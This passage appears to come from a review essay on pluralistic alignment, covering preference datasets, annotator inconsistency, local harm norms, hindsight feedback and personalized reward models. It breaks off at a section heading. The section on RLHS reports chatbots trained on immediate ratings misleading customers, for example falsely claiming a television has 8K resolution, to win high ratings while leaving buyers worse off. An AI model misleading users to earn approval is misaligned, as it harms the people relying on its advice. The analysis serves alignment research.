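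Contrasting answers may have a drawback. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced RLHF's worst theoretical losses to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model writes, and this method creates such a mismatch on purpose. Zhang and colleagues probably reduced the problem by training the model on the preferred answers before applying DPO. The method also depends on how a model represents diverse values, so members of a community still can't choose an answer they would want if no model generates it.

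### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, so researchers can learn more about each person. Annotators also explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons, which preserves some of the reasons that an ordinary rating task doesn't record.

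The instructions told annotators to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. The quality checks were attention tests, which suited this aim better than honeypot questions that treat one opinion as correct. For example, a request for a school science essay might come with one essay and three unrelated answers about a cruise, a recipe and a joke. Failing the test suggests that an annotator isn't reading, whatever their values.

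The annotators were less representative than the people in the YouGov survey. In India, 69% were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. Everyone had to know some English because the instructions were in English. The researchers provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it on education.

At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so it is possible to see directly how opinions divide. However, the researchers had a language model write the shared prompts and told it to avoid mental and emotional health, physical health and politics. These exclusions would probably have ruled out both the message about loss that motivates the study and the earlier request for help with acute stress. Annotators could raise such subjects in their own prompts, but each of those would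 usually provide only one person's choice to learn from.

### Differences between countries and within them

In Zhang and colleagues' study of the answers people want, scores on Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions followed much the same pattern in all five countries, and the large differences were between people in the same country. The same dimensions separate countries well in the World Values Survey. The researchers suspect the results differ because their study used everyday requests, while the World Values Survey asked about God, abortion and national pride. Two people who disagree about all three may still want the same advice on public speaking.

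A national average can be a poor guide to individual preferences. In an invented example, the average score is 0.45 in one country and 0.55 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each. If the two populations are the same size, country accounts for only about 6% of the variance in scores. If scores are also normally distributed, a random person from the second country would score higher than a random person from the first about 64% of the time. A developer who built a separate model for each country would therefore often guess wrong about individuals.

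Noise in the survey scores exaggerates the variation within countries, so country could explain more of the true variation than the measured share. Country could also matter more for contested subjects. PRISM steered people towards those, and its model rankings differed between regions, although the regional samples were small.

This matters for attempts to turn existing opinion surveys into training data. *PLURAL* (2026) describes a dataset based on an international values survey with more than 150,000 respondents. The published version samples respondents from 20 countries. A language model receives a respondent's demographic profile and survey answers, then writes a request and an answer that this person would supposedly prefer. The respondent never saw that answer, so the result is a model's translation of a stated judgement, even though it looks like an in-task rating. The researchers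 checked by hand that the dataset was faithful to the survey, but this can't establish that the respondents would have made those choices, and Zhang and colleagues' results give reason to doubt it.

### Norms about what people may say

A local norm is a shared expectation about what people may say or do, and it can differ from what most people would personally choose. In South Korea, for instance, writing someone's name in red ink is taboo. A Korean who finds this silly may still want a chatbot to mention it before they print party name tags in red, so an average of personal preferences could fail to reflect the norm.

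Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, made an early attempt to record such differences. They paid native speakers of eight languages to write prompts that might provoke harmful answers and to label each harm as global or local. People across the world recognise global harms, such as help with suicide, as harmful, whereas understanding a local harm takes knowledge of a culture or its history. For example, one Filipino prompt asked why the Badjao should not be educated, which is more hurtful if one knows that they are an indigenous people whom the education system has left out.

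Of the 7,419 prompts, 34% concerned local harms. The share ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino, but these figures reflect what annotators thought to write and how they understood the labels, so they don't measure how many taboos a culture has.

The two kinds of harm were related. Training only on examples of local harm reduced harmful answers to the global prompts by 78%, while training only on global examples reduced them by 66%. A developer may therefore not need to list every local taboo to make some progress. However, GPT-4 judged the answers, and it was more lenient than native speakers, who rated 30.5% of one trained model's answers harmful, compared with GPT-4's 14.4%.

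Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) found in *SEA-SafeguardBench* that local people often disagree about local harms. Native speakers from seven Southeast Asian countries wrote or checked the material, and for one part of it, four annotators labelled each request and answer as safe or unsafe. They disagreed more about cultural material than about general harms. For example, some considered criticism of the Thai royal family safe and others did not. According to the paper, such criticism is legal but insulting the family is not. The researchers added a third label, "sensitive", for items without a clear majority, so the disagreement remains visible in the data.

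The researchers then tested classifiers that developers use to block harmful text. Average scores were about 36 points lower out of 100 on prompts that required knowledge of local taboos than on general harms, whether the prompts were in English or in a regional language, so translation is evidently not the main obstacle. But part of the drop may come from the scoring. The classifiers could answer only "safe" or "harmful", and the researchers counted sensitive prompts as safe. This left fewer harmful prompts to find, which lowers even the score for random guessing.

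Newer assistants know many local norms but often fail to apply them. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on customs from ten countries. The models recognised the problem 83.2% of the time when a short question centred on the custom, but only 49.9% of the time when the custom was a minor detail in a longer everyday request. Recognition in the longer requests averaged 69.5% for American norms and 37.7% for Indian ones, though each country was tested in its own language, which may explain some of the gap.

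Two native speakers per country reviewed this material, and the researchers discarded any item that either considered invalid. This keeps out stereotypes but may also remove norms that people in the country dispute. The test also rewards a model for pointing out the custom every time, which a user who already knows it may find patronising.

### Other people's requests

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents judged answers to requests they hadn't made themselves, and might have used different criteria for their own. Someone who reads "I'm struggling with a loss" in a survey can say which answer seems kinder, but they are probably not grieving at the time, and the survey doesn't record it if they are. A religious person might choose the answer about faith on a questionnaire but find it unbearable from a machine on the night someone close to them dies.

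PRISM comes closer to real use because participants wrote their own messages. But they were doing a paid task that took 70 minutes on average, and the instructions asked for controversial subjects. Someone who asked for relationship advice rated the answer immediately, before they could try it.

A single survey also can't show whether someone who chose sympathy over practical advice always prefers it or was only having a bad day. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people on different days and record what was happening in their lives.

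## Tests of whether ratings match what people value

PRISM's participants were asked about the same qualities in a survey and after every conversation, so researchers can compare their stated judgements with their in-task ratings. In the survey, they scored how important it was that a model be factual, safe, creative and so on. After each conversation, they scored how well the opening answer they had rated highest had done on each quality, and then how much each quality had mattered in choosing it over the other answers.

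Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the survey scores and either set of later scores. The two later sets correlated strongly with each other, except on safety. Calling creativity important in the survey therefore does little to predict whether someone will later say it decided their choice.

Kirk and colleagues offer several explanations. People may struggle to say what they want in the abstract, or may give the answer they think researchers approve of. Someone may care about safety but find none of the models' responses safe, or never raise a subject where safety matters. The task can also create its own incentives, for instance if someone who values safety finds a provocative model entertaining to talk to.

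The comparison with performance scores was unlikely to show much, because how well an answer did on safety needn't depend on how much the rater cares about safety. The scores for why people chose an answer are a fairer comparison, but they cluster near 100, which leaves little variation to correlate. Answers to the survey question about whether a model should share the participant's values did vary, but a score near the middle could come from someone who finds the matter moderately important or someone who has never thought about it.

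Unsteady answers also weaken correlations. The reliability of a score is the correlation between two measurements of the same thing in the same people. If the survey score has reliability $\rho_s$ and the in-task score $\rho_t$, a standard formula gives the correlation that researchers can expect to observe:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_s\,\rho_t}$$

If the measures of what people want in general and what they choose each have a reliability of 0.4, even a perfect match between the two would appear as a correlation of 0.4. PRISM's participants took the survey only once, so nobody can calculate the survey's reliability from the data.

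### Four types of response

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people's ratings are often unsteady because they have no settled preference. They draw on sixty years of survey research, beginning with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers. People without an opinion may answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The paper sorts responses into four types, with these examples from PRISM of one person giving the same answer different scores.

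| Type | What lies behind the rating | Example | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
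| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully formed | A reply agreeing that no insurrection leader can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Use for training |

Asking annotators the same question again can't show whether they understand a word differently from one another. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each will repeat their own choice of reply to the request about stress, and both will look reliable.

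### Counting inconsistent pairs

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In PluriHarms, 100 Americans scored the harmfulness of 150 requests from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues searched each dataset for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

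The 35.7% figure for PluriHarms comes from only seven pairs of requests, each rated by up to 100 people. In four of the pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged one request to be more harmful. For example, both requests in one pair ask for a story about children tormenting a cat, but one also asks for a description of the cat's injuries. In 106 comparisons, annotators agreed with the researchers and scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher, but the researchers still counted these comparisons as inconsistent.

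The other three pairs are a better test because the two prompts in each pair request the same thing in different words. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these comparisons. The share was 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person scored one of the reactor requests 100 and the other 0. Annotators also rated one reactor request about 15 points more harmful on average, so hiring more annotators would not remove the effect of wording. However, few people without technical training could tell that the two requests were equivalent.

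The paper also gives a median of 56.4% for PRISM, which would mean that the typical annotator contradicted themselves on more than half of their similar pairs. This figure can't describe the same 683 pairs as the 19.9%, because in earlier drafts only 26.55% of PRISM's annotators had any inconsistent pair, which would make the median zero. The 56.4% apparently comes from a pool of 43,933 pairs in the appendix, of which 54.9% were inconsistent.

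That larger pool probably contains many different answers to the same message. Four answers to an opening message make six pairs, so PRISM's 8,011 conversations could supply about 48,000 pairs with identical prompts. Someone who scored a good answer 80 and a poor answer to the same message 40 would count as inconsistent. The rate also stayed between 54% and 55% no matter how similar the researchers required the prompts to be, which suggests that something other than the prompts caused the differences.

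The smaller pool has a milder form of the same problem. Only 65 of its 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers, and only 44 of those 65 also had both answers from the same model.

### The 44 repeated ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues classified these 44 cases by hand as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement artifacts and one genuine preference. They judged all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, to be non-attitudes. This is partly a result of the method, because one criterion was whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a stable preference about such content. They also acknowledge that a sample of only changed ratings can't show how common each type is overall.

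One person in the paper scored the same reply, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", 10, 50 and 100. It is hard to think of a value that would explain those scores, but PRISM's interface might explain some of them. Scores in the dataset bunch at 50, where the slider starts. The person may have given the 100 just to choose an acceptable model, since the conversation continued with the top-rated one.

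Some of the other cases may not be repeats over time. After the opening round, PRISM showed two answers from the same model, and a short message can easily get the same reply twice. In one case, a participant scored the same reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" 100 and 50. The participant is unlikely to have typed that sentence word for word in two conversations. Someone who saw one reply twice and moved only one slider could have produced these scores. Such a rating is still poor training data, but it isn't evidence of whether the person's preferences last.

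### Removing half the annotators

The paper's best-known result is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. Annotators there rated each request only once, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency indirectly. They grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each annotator $a$ and theme $t$:

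$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s scores within theme } t}{\text{average variance of } a\text{'s scores in random groups of the same size}}$$

A low ratio means a person gives similar scores to requests on the same theme. But these requests can differ greatly in how harmful they are, since PluriHarms deliberately ranges from benign to dangerous. An annotator might score five privacy requests 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and give the same scores a week later. Their ratio could still be close to 1, which the paper interprets as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

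The filter removed the half of annotators whose ratio was above the median. On average, they had rated requests 13.2 points less harmful than the half it kept. Because the two halves are equal in size, removing one shifts the overall mean by half that difference, or about 6.6 points. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the shift as the full 13.2 points.

To compare verdicts, they repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took the majority verdict, with a score of 50 as the threshold for harm. Panels of below-median annotators reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and panels of above-median annotators did so on 11 (7.3%). The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of 150, so the headline figure may be their sum, but the paper doesn't show the calculation.

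Li and colleagues had chosen mostly borderline requests, on which a small panel's verdict can easily change. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report a comparison with removing a random half of the annotators, which would show how many verdicts change anyway. They also did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they call it an open question whether filtering would improve one.

Another result from PluriHarms suggests that individual annotators rated with some consistency. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's scores for 100 requests and had it predict that person's scores for the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it received the group's average scores instead. Random ratings would not have improved its predictions. But a personal habit of giving high or low scores would have, so the result doesn't prove that people held stable views about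 particular harms.

### Absent preferences and changed situations

Suppose that on Monday and again on Thursday, someone compares the same two replies to the request about stress. They choose practical advice the first time and sympathy the second. In Ghafouri and colleagues' scheme, the change is a sign that there may have been no preference to measure. In Arzberger and colleagues' theory, the weight of a value depends on the situation, so the change would be expected if Thursday was a much worse day.

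The two positions are more similar than they seem. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak but real preference, and that training on it can be defensible. But they also propose testing whether annotators repeat their choices, and they interpret repeating a choice only about half the time as a sign that the annotator is probably producing non-attitudes. This test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

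In an invented example, one annotator is calm on 60% of days and distressed on 40%. They always choose advice when calm and sympathy when distressed, so their choices on two random days match with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. A second annotator has no preference and chooses at random, picking advice 60% of the time, so their choices also match 52% of the time. Filtering by consistency would discard both, including the one whose choices show what a distressed person wants. Recording each annotator's state with each choice would distinguish them, because the first always makes the same choice in the same state.

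| Chance that two choices match | Same state on both days | Different states |
|---|---|---|
| Choice depends on state | 100% | 0% |
| Choice is random | 52% | 52% |

Researchers who record people's circumstances alongside repeated items should ask about those circumstances before showing the answers, because people might otherwise describe their mood in a way that fits their choice. They also need several ratings from the same person in the same state, to find out how much that person's ratings vary for no apparent reason. Researchers could also swap the positions of the two answers. If position changes people's choices as much as distress does, the task itself is probably flawed.

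Existing studies have already put the same questions to people repeatedly. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, and answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers varied only the order of presentation. This design measures how often answers change, but it doesn't account for other changes in participants' lives.

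*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) also repeated a scenario across sessions and compared how often each person changed their answer with how stable a model of that person's decisions was. It found evidence that preferences change in different ways in different people. The paper argues that training should follow changes from reflection or experience and ignore those from fatigue or inattention.

There is less evidence on comparisons between chatbot answers, which is what RLHF uses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs of answers again after three days. Their choices were less consistent when they had originally called an answer "slightly better" than when they had called it "much better", so the researchers tested models only on the "much better" pairs. This makes the test more reliable, but it may also remove the cases where situation matters most, because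 a person's mood may decide between two good answers.

Repeating items is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget, and they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. That is enough to catch someone who answers at random on easy items, but with 20 repeats, a match rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Dividing the repeats by mood would widen the margin further.

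Even with very good data, developers would have to decide which influences on people's choices a model should learn from. Tiredness might predict someone's choices as well as distress does, but few developers would want a model to learn from it. Few would want it to learn from an annotator's distress about someone else's request either, which is the risk that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe.

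### Judgements after the outcome

Repeated ratings still come before an answer has had any effect. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined what changes when people judge a chatbot after learning how its advice turned out. An immediate rating depends partly on the rater's prediction of the outcome, which the chatbot can influence. If it wrongly claims that a television has 8K resolution, a customer who needs 8K will be pleased at first, but not once the television arrives.

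Their main test was a simulated shop with three products whose features only the chatbot could see. The customer needed one particular feature and often preferred a low price. Liang and colleagues scored the result for the customer as

$$U = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the product lacks the feature} \\ 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price with the feature}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

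If the cheapest 8K television costs $1,438 and the customer buys another 8K model for $1,860, the score is about 0.77.

A larger language model played the customer during training and compared conversations with two shops. In the RLHF condition it chose between them immediately, while in the hindsight simulation condition it first learned whether the simulated purchase had met the requirement. A small Llama model trained with immediate feedback reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the customer's score fell to −0.71. With hindsight, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but the customer's score was higher, at 0.18.

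Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in these two ways. Each person rated the chatbot, learned whether any purchase met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the product, which the researchers counted as regret.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
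| Customer's score $U$ | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings barely differ, although one chatbot was much worse for its customers. This is direct evidence that in-task ratings can fail to reflect what people care about, even when they are attentive and know exactly what they want. The second ratings are still not quite situated judgements, because the task took about five minutes, the researchers had assigned the requirement, and the consequence was a message on a screen rather than a useless television.

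### Simulated outcomes

Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes because letting people experience real ones would be slow and sometimes unethical. A simulation doesn't have to be very accurate to remove the incentive to mislead. As long as the simulator doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims, the chatbot can't make the outcome look better by exaggerating. The customer's score was 0.12 when the small Llama model being trained also simulated the outcomes, and 0.18 when a much larger model simulated them.

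The paper also calculates how far ahead an evaluator needs to see. Suppose rewards at each step lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and each further step into the future counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. Ignoring everything after $N$ steps then changes the estimated difference between two outcomes by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the possible error is about 3.1 times the range of a single step's reward when $N$ is 10, and 0.05 times that range when $N$ is 50. Late effects can therefore matter a great deal if the simulation stops early. The bound holds only if the steps the evaluator sees are accurate.

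To check whether the language model was a fair substitute for human customers, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The model agreed with the majority every time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and a model that agreed with the majority 75% of the time would still match it on all ten about 6% of the time. Comparing the model only with the majority also leaves out the people who disagreed.

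Simulation is easy for shopping because the product list already records whether a television has 8K resolution. For the person who asked about stress, a simulator would have to predict whether sympathy or a plan would leave them better off a week later. It would still lack information about that person's state, so it could only rely on what usually helps stressed people. Liang and colleagues suggest simulations tailored to individual users as future work.

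Feedback on an outcome, even a real one, may not reveal that another option was better. In one of their failures, a chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $950 dishwasher with adjustable racks and did not mention a $770 one that also had them. The purchase met the requirement, so feedback on that purchase alone gave no reason to correct the recommendation. In a shop, the evaluator could see every product before giving a rating, and Liang and colleagues tested a version that works this way. But the person who asked about stress may find out only whether sympathy helped, not what practical advice would have done.

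## Training experiments with different raters, merging rules and reward models

Liang and colleagues changed when people judge a chatbot. Other researchers changed who does the judging, how the ratings are merged, or what information the reward model receives, and measured the effects. The most complete experiment on raters and merging rules used real people, but most of the work on reward models used simulated people.

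### Ratings from the United States and Germany

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person read five exchanges with a language model and rated every answer for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 exchanges, with about three raters per exchange.

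To get deliberately rough material, the researchers used only prompts about gender and took the answers from a model without safety filters. They told the model to answer some prompts as someone who believes in patriarchy and others as an empathetic person.

Raters disagreed about the same exchange 85.3% of the time, and some of the disagreement followed demographic lines. According to the paper, men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, which is a difference in odds. If half of women rate an answer above some point on the toxicity scale, about 45% of otherwise similar men would do so. On emotional awareness, the same conversion gives 59% of Black raters scoring an answer above a point that 50% of white raters do, and 56% of conservatives for 50% of liberals. Whether raters lived in Germany or the United States made no statistically significant difference to their ratings of any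 of the five qualities. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that people differ mostly within countries, although comparing two rich Western countries is an easy test of it.

### Training on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. All seven were "uncensored" versions or had lost their safety training. For each comparison, the researchers trained one copy on each group's ratings, using the same number of ratings from each. GPT-4o-mini then gave each of the trained models' answers a toxicity score from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no rating for emotional awareness.

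| Ratings used for training | Quality scored | Difference between the two models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal rather than conservative | Emotional awareness | +4.9 points |
| White rather than Black | Emotional awareness | +4.6 points |
| Women's rather than men's | Toxicity | −3.5 points |

These are averages over the seven models, in hundredths of the scale. The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures of 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4.

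The choice of raters therefore changes a model, though only modestly. Demographic tables of annotators can't show this effect. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24 points, about seven times the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. Presumably most people in every group preferred the milder answers to prompts like these. Agreement on toxicity within each group was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44.

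The emotional awareness results are harder to interpret. Black and conservative raters found the answers more emotionally aware than white and liberal raters did, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower. Ali and colleagues say the models trained on white and liberal feedback achieved higher emotional awareness. That is true by the single standard GPT-4o-mini applied to every answer, but the study's premise is that groups judge these qualities by different standards. A model trained on Black raters' feedback might seem more emotionally aware to Black users but get a lower score from GPT-4o-mini. Two experts checked GPT-4o-mini's judgments on 50 answers and agreed 85% of the time, which shows only that its judgments resemble theirs.

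It would help to have Black and white raters both score the two models without knowing which is which. If each group preferred the model trained on that group's ratings, the groups would want different things. If both groups preferred the same model, one set of ratings would be better training data.

### Rating scales

Toxicity fell by 0.242 when Ali and colleagues trained on the five-point ratings, by 0.225 with three points and by 0.198 with two. They conclude that five-point scales are 22% more effective than binary ones.

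Raters used only the five-point scale. The researchers converted those ratings to the shorter scales afterwards, and for the two-point version they dropped every neutral rating. DPO needs pairs in which one answer is rated higher than the other. A rater who marks one answer "agree" and another "strongly agree" has ranked them, but on the two-point scale both become "agree" and the ranking is lost. The two-point model therefore probably had fewer usable comparisons to learn from. The result is a good reason to keep distinctions that raters have already made, but it provides little evidence of how people would rate if a form offered them only "toxic" and "not toxic".

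### Five merging rules

The same problem affects the paper's best-known result, that keeping all the ratings reduces toxicity 53% more than a majority vote.

| Rule | Ratings left for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater chosen at random | 1,761 | −0.146 |
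| Keep only unanimous answers | about 260 | −0.039 |

The middle column follows from the paper's description of the rules, and the last figure depends on the assumption that raters disagreed about toxicity as often as they did overall. The rules left very different amounts of data. Requiring full consensus removed about 85% of the answers, so that rule's poor result may have little to do with how it treats disagreement.

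Averaging, majority vote and random choice are easier to compare because each leaves one rating per answer. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, with a third as many ratings. It uses what every rater said but, like the other two methods, removes the disagreement between them. Using every rater's view is therefore a simpler explanation for the results than the one Ali and colleagues give, which is that disagreement is a useful signal. With three raters and five possible ratings, all three will often differ, and the majority rule then picks one at random. This may be why it did hardly better than choosing a random rater.

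Lower toxicity is also an odd measure of whether a merging rule treats people fairly. A rule that gave more influence to a minority with unusual views could represent the raters better and still produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores as more toxic.

In a last experiment, Ali and colleagues trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, less than the 0.243 reduction from training on toxicity alone. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, lowered it by only 0.020. GRPO scores new answers that the model writes during training, but the researchers derived the scores from human ratings, which exist only for the original answers. The difference between DPO and GRPO may therefore reflect how the researchers set up the scores as much as the methods themselves.

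### Reward models with a written context

Even a developer who keeps every rating still doesn't know why people gave them. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, added a written context $z$ to the reward model's input. It might say that the user is a doctor, or that the answer should be formal. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes

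$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, z) = \sigma\big(r(x,z,y_1) - r(x,z,y_2)\big)$$

When the context is unknown, the developer can estimate how likely each possibility is and average the scores, so that $r(x,y) = \sum_z \hat p(z \mid x)\, r(x,z,y)$. This can go wrong in two ways, and Pitis and colleagues proved a bound that separates them. Let $\Delta_z$ be the true difference in value between two answers in context $z$, and $\hat\Delta_z$ the reward model's estimate of it. The error in the overall difference is at most

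$$\sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\big|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z\big| \;+\; \sum_z \big|\hat\Delta_z\big|\,\big|p(z \mid x) - \hat p(z \mid x)\big|$$

The first sum comes from misjudging the answers in a known context, and the second from misjudging which context applies.

In the earlier invented example of the request about stress, 20% of people are distressed and gain 10 from sympathy, while the rest gain 1 from advice. Sympathy's advantage is 10 for the distressed people and −1 for the rest, or 1.2 on average. A reward model that has both values right but uses 5% as the share of distressed people would calculate an average of −0.45 and score advice higher. The error of 1.65 comes entirely from the second sum, and 1.5 of it comes from the distressed group, because a mistake about a context's frequency has a larger effect when more is at stake in that context.

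To test whether reward models use context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in pairs, where changing the context reverses which answer is preferred. In one pair, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and a reward model can reliably pick the better of two answers only by using the context. The answer with nutritional facts is better if the essay is for a nutrition class, and the one about the restaurant trade is better if it is for a business competition.

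| Reward model | Context names what matters | Context describes a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion, before training on such pairs | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same Mistral model after training | 98.5% | 96.2% |

Scenarios were harder because the reward model had to infer what the situation called for. Real users are more likely to mention a situation than to list criteria. The trained model's near-perfect scores were on examples like those in its training data. On a dataset from other researchers, training raised its accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%.

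The main failure was that reward models often ignored the context. In one test, the context stated that bad answers should get higher ratings, so a reward model that followed it should have disagreed with most of the original human preferences. The Mistral model still agreed with 65% of them before training and 52% afterwards. GPT-4 Turbo did better, agreeing with only 39%. In 2026, Choi and colleagues found a similar problem in newer models when they placed local customs inside longer requests.

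Results on real preferences were also less impressive. Pitis and colleagues took 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and had GPT-4 guess a context for each. This raised the trained model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 could see which answer the person had chosen before it wrote the context, accuracy reached 90.9%, but this result is partly circular because a context written that way can reveal the choice. The small gain from guessing suggests that a model can't infer most people's circumstances from their prompts alone.

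### Reward models that infer a type of person

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, did without a written context. In their method, $z$ is a short list of numbers that summarises a person, and an encoder, a second network trained with the reward model, estimates it from a few choices by that person:

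$$z \sim q_\psi\big(z \mid \text{the person's earlier choices}\big), \qquad P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, z) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,z) - r(x,y_2,z)\big)$$

Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\psi}\big[\log P(\text{the person's choice} \mid x, z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\psi(z \mid \text{earlier choices}) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards correct predictions of the person's next choice. The second penalizes the encoder for moving far from a common starting distribution $p(z)$, which stops it from inferring too much from two or three choices.

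Comparisons don't put the scores for different types of people on a common scale, so the scores for one type can be many times larger than those for another. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each score with the answer's Borda count, calculated separately for each type of person.

The main language test used simulated users built from a public dataset in which every answer has separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. One type of user always chose the more helpful answer, and the other always chose the more honest one. Before predicting a user's choice, the new method's reward model received two to eight of that user's other choices. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, it predicted 74.8% of choices correctly, compared with 49.8% for a standard reward model. Distributional preference learning, which can detect that users disagree but can't identify which preference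 a particular user has, scored 49.6%. With Llama 2 7B, the new method reached 76.4%.

The baselines are close to 50% because the researchers removed the pairs on which all users agreed or were undecided. The test therefore shows that the method can tell opposed users apart, but not how much it would help in ordinary use, where people often agree. When the number of user types rose to four, the method's accuracy fell to 61.5%, compared with 53.5% for the standard model. Real users don't fall into four types or always choose by the same rule.

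A profile in plain words may work about as well as a list of numbers. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles, had GPT-4 Turbo make choices for each, and then asked it to reconstruct each profile from a sample of those choices. Their reward model predicted other choices with 52.8% accuracy without a profile, 63.7% with a profile based on two choices, 76.2% with one based on 32, and 80.3% with the original profile. For one of the five, though, the profile based on 32 choices raised accuracy only from 53% to 60.5%.

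### Lasting traits and passing states

The two methods recover different kinds of hidden context, as the request about stress shows. With the benefits unchanged from before, a fifth of the people in one population always need sympathy, while everyone in the other needs it on the one day in five when they are distressed. A standard reward model is trained on the same 80–20 split in both cases and favours advice.

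| Average benefit per request | Written context gives the person's current state | Type inferred from choices on earlier days |
|---|---|---|
| One person in five always needs sympathy | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Everyone needs it one day in five | 2.8 | 0.8 |

In the first population, people's earlier choices show who needs sympathy, and knowing who is distressed today adds nothing. In the second, everyone's earlier choices look alike, so the encoder does no better than a separate reward model for each person would.

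The encoder could detect a person's temporary state if all their choices came from the same sitting, but a distressed person would then have to compare several pairs of answers before getting help. Poddar and colleagues found in simulated robot tasks that choosing the most informative questions halved the number needed, but even two or three may be too many for someone in distress.

A written context can describe both a lasting trait and a current state, so in principle it covers both populations, but someone has to supply it. During annotation, a developer could ask raters for it. During use, it has to come from what the user has written, from asking the user, or from a guess like the ones that added so little on Chatbot Arena.

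### Training for the worst-off group

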